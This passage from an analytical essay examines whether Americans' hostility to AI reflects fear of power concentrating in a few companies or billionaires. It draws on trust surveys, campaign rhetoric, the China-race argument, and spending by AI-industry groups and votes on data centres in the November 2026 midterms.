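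None of these results shows what people would choose if the strongest AI had to belong either to a few companies or to the government. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* came closest, with questions about "AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies" and about whom people trust more to judge a model. These questions are about safety, so a respondent could prefer that the government inspect AI and still fear government ownership of it.

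In an older survey, people who distrusted AI companies also tended to distrust governments. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 1,099 US adults gave to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. Trust in governments as part of the AI system correlated at 0.68 with an index of trust in AI companies.

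People who trusted the companies less also tended to show more support for slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.41). Bullock and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of each kind of trust with the others held constant. They measured support in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| For each rise of 1 SD in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans on advanced AI |
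|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 SD | −0.11 SD |
| The same, also allowing for perceived risk | −0.14 SD | +0.05 SD, not significant |
| Trust in government | +0.23 SD | +0.20 SD |
| The same, also allowing for perceived risk | +0.16 SD | +0.12 SD |

Bullock and colleagues found that distrust of AI companies still predicted support for a slowdown after they adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was. It no longer predicted support for bans, so people who distrust the companies seem to favour bans mainly because they also think AI is dangerous. The risk questions covered extinction and harm to oneself, the country and future generations, but not control by a few people. Fear of such control could explain some of the remaining link between distrust and support for a slowdown, though a belief that the companies are careless could equally explain it.

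The positive effect of trust in government in the regression mostly means that, among people with similar trust in the companies and in AI, those who think governments are capable of regulating AI are more likely to support restrictions. Two of the three questions in that index are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting them. On the third, which is directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also trusted the companies. These findings are all correlational, and date from a time when most Americans had known about ChatGPT for only a few months.

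Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. State ownership of AI might therefore alarm fewer people in Southeast Asia.

### How campaigners talk about a powerful few

Politicians who attack AI companies tend to combine several dangers. After the November 2026 elections, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House of Representatives, said Democrats must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). His statement blames the same people for job loss, concentration of power and physical harm, so a voter who worries about only one of these can still agree with it.

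The theme also attracts people on the right. The Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026 included Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, who once managed a Republican senator's campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described data centres as a symbol of corruption from "Big Tech oligarchs". But a conservative who distrusts federal power could share Sanders' view of the billionaires and still reject his fund.

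Public Citizen's April 2026 memo claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists show support for regulation, which people can support without opposing AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, contradicts the memo's claim. In its October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 61 per cent at least somewhat supported research involving AI, and about 20 per cent opposed it. The memo also says its findings hold across a decade of polling, yet the oldest poll on its list dates from December 2021.

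That 2021 poll is also the only one in the memo about the size of technology companies. Three-quarters of respondents said the companies were too big. The rest of the memo is about regulation, jobs, children, fake videos and weapons. Public Citizen uses this material to call for a "crackdown against Big Tech", but it has collected hardly any evidence that voters want one because they fear rule by a few.

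Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, wrote in the site's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* that he was surprised by how widespread hostility to AI had become, well beyond educated and left-leaning people like his readers. He wondered how much of it came from "anti-oligarchic sentiment", the feeling that a handful of enormously rich men are remaking society for themselves. He thinks AI may have become a symbol of a future that has no place for most people.

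Marshall offers this as a question, and warns that an idea can be logical without being what people feel. Researchers writing for The Conversation asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Thirteen per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, but the respondent the researchers quote under that heading wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Few people, then, gave a reason like Marshall's, at least when the subject was data centres. He could still be right about why they find the other reasons so persuasive, since people may resent higher bills more when they think the money goes to billionaires.

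His idea also implies that people feel powerless over AI. Eom and colleagues call it essential to understand whether the public feels it influences AI's development, but their results address this only indirectly. Twenty-nine per cent agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, are designed to operate in the public's best interest, and 42 per cent disagreed. Americans were somewhat more willing to support industry funding for AI research (52 per cent) than federal funding (47 per cent). This counts slightly against the theory that Americans mainly resent corporate control, though some may just object to spending taxes on AI research.

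### The case against this kind of talk

Opponents argue that such language exaggerates the danger and encourages bad policy. The leaders of Leading the Future, a group that funds candidates favourable to the AI industry, have accused its critics of "demagoguery". Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. Sam Altman has repeatedly called a jobs apocalypse unlikely. If he is right, the case for a fund to compensate displaced workers would be weaker.

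The failure of some past warnings gives the opponents some support. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds that AI disinformation did not become a direct problem in the 2024 or 2026 elections, despite predictions that it would disrupt them. Since misinformation tops several lists of public fears, this is a reason to treat such lists as poor forecasts. It is weaker evidence about concentration of power, which would build up over years and might be hard to see in any one election.

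The argument about China is more serious because it is also about who will control AI. If a small group will hold the most capable AI whatever America does, Americans have reason to prefer a group subject to their own laws to the leaders of a one-party state. On this view, a country that slows down its companies doesn't prevent power from being concentrated, and may only let a worse group hold it.

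But the argument supports keeping a lead over China more than it supports letting any particular people hold that lead. The United States could require loyalty audits, or give several companies access to the strongest systems, without necessarily falling behind. A race also gives a government a reason to take control of AI development, which would increase the danger at home.

Campaign advertisements have made a simpler version of the case. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes the first two television ads from the group Leading the Future, from December 2025. One praised a Texas Republican for supporting technology investment "so we can defeat China", without mentioning AI. The other attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, and claimed that his approach would "crush innovation" and lead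 to job losses. Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a single national framework that would create jobs and protect users and families.

Voters seem unconvinced by the China argument, though the polling on it has flaws. Public Citizen cites a July 2024 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose. A fairer question would also have mentioned the risk that China might be first. The more neutral AP-NORC poll of October 2026 also suggests that voters are unconvinced, since far more adults gave high importance to human control of AI than to competing with China.

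### The midterm elections of November 2026

Both sides spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November, and both got much of their money from people in the AI industry. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name), supports stricter rules. Half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

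NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. The difference in success rates means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

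The most expensive fight over AI was Bores' June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost and blamed AI "oligarchs". Voters who disliked AI money in politics had little chance to reject it in that race, because the group supporting Bores was also AI-funded.

This spending is a small example of the political influence that experts fear AI money will buy. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, told Scripps News that "a really small group of people" was trying to influence the election. But the results show that such influence has limits. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where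 Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

But the donors may not need to win most races. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or diluting regulation is much easier than passing it, because a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. A company that wants to remain free of rules can succeed by keeping enough lawmakers on its side, even if most voters disagree.

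Voters were clearer about data centres than about any company. By The Conversation's count, they approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict the centres. NDTV Profit, evidently counting differently, reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and the measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. The votes are still strong evidence of opposition, because people were deciding on the data centres themselves rather than on a candidate with views on many subjects.

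It is harder to show that AI changed which party won. In an NBC News exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin describe, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. But most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area still voted Republican.

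An article in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits. That link could arise without data centres changing anyone's vote. A person who had turned against Trump, for example, might also have turned against the data centres he promoted. In the NBC exit poll, 63 per cent of voters disapproved of Trump, and 44 per cent said they had voted partly to oppose him.

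The poll's question on national priorities did not offer AI as an answer. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report, lists the six options, with the economy first at 39 per cent and the state of democracy second at 33 per cent. Seventy-nine per cent of those who chose democracy voted for Democrats. Some of them may have been worried about what AI's owners could do to democracy, but others would have been thinking of Trump, elections or the courts. The exit-poll findings on AI concern data centres and whether AI does more harm than good, so they cannot show how many people voted against the power of AI companies.
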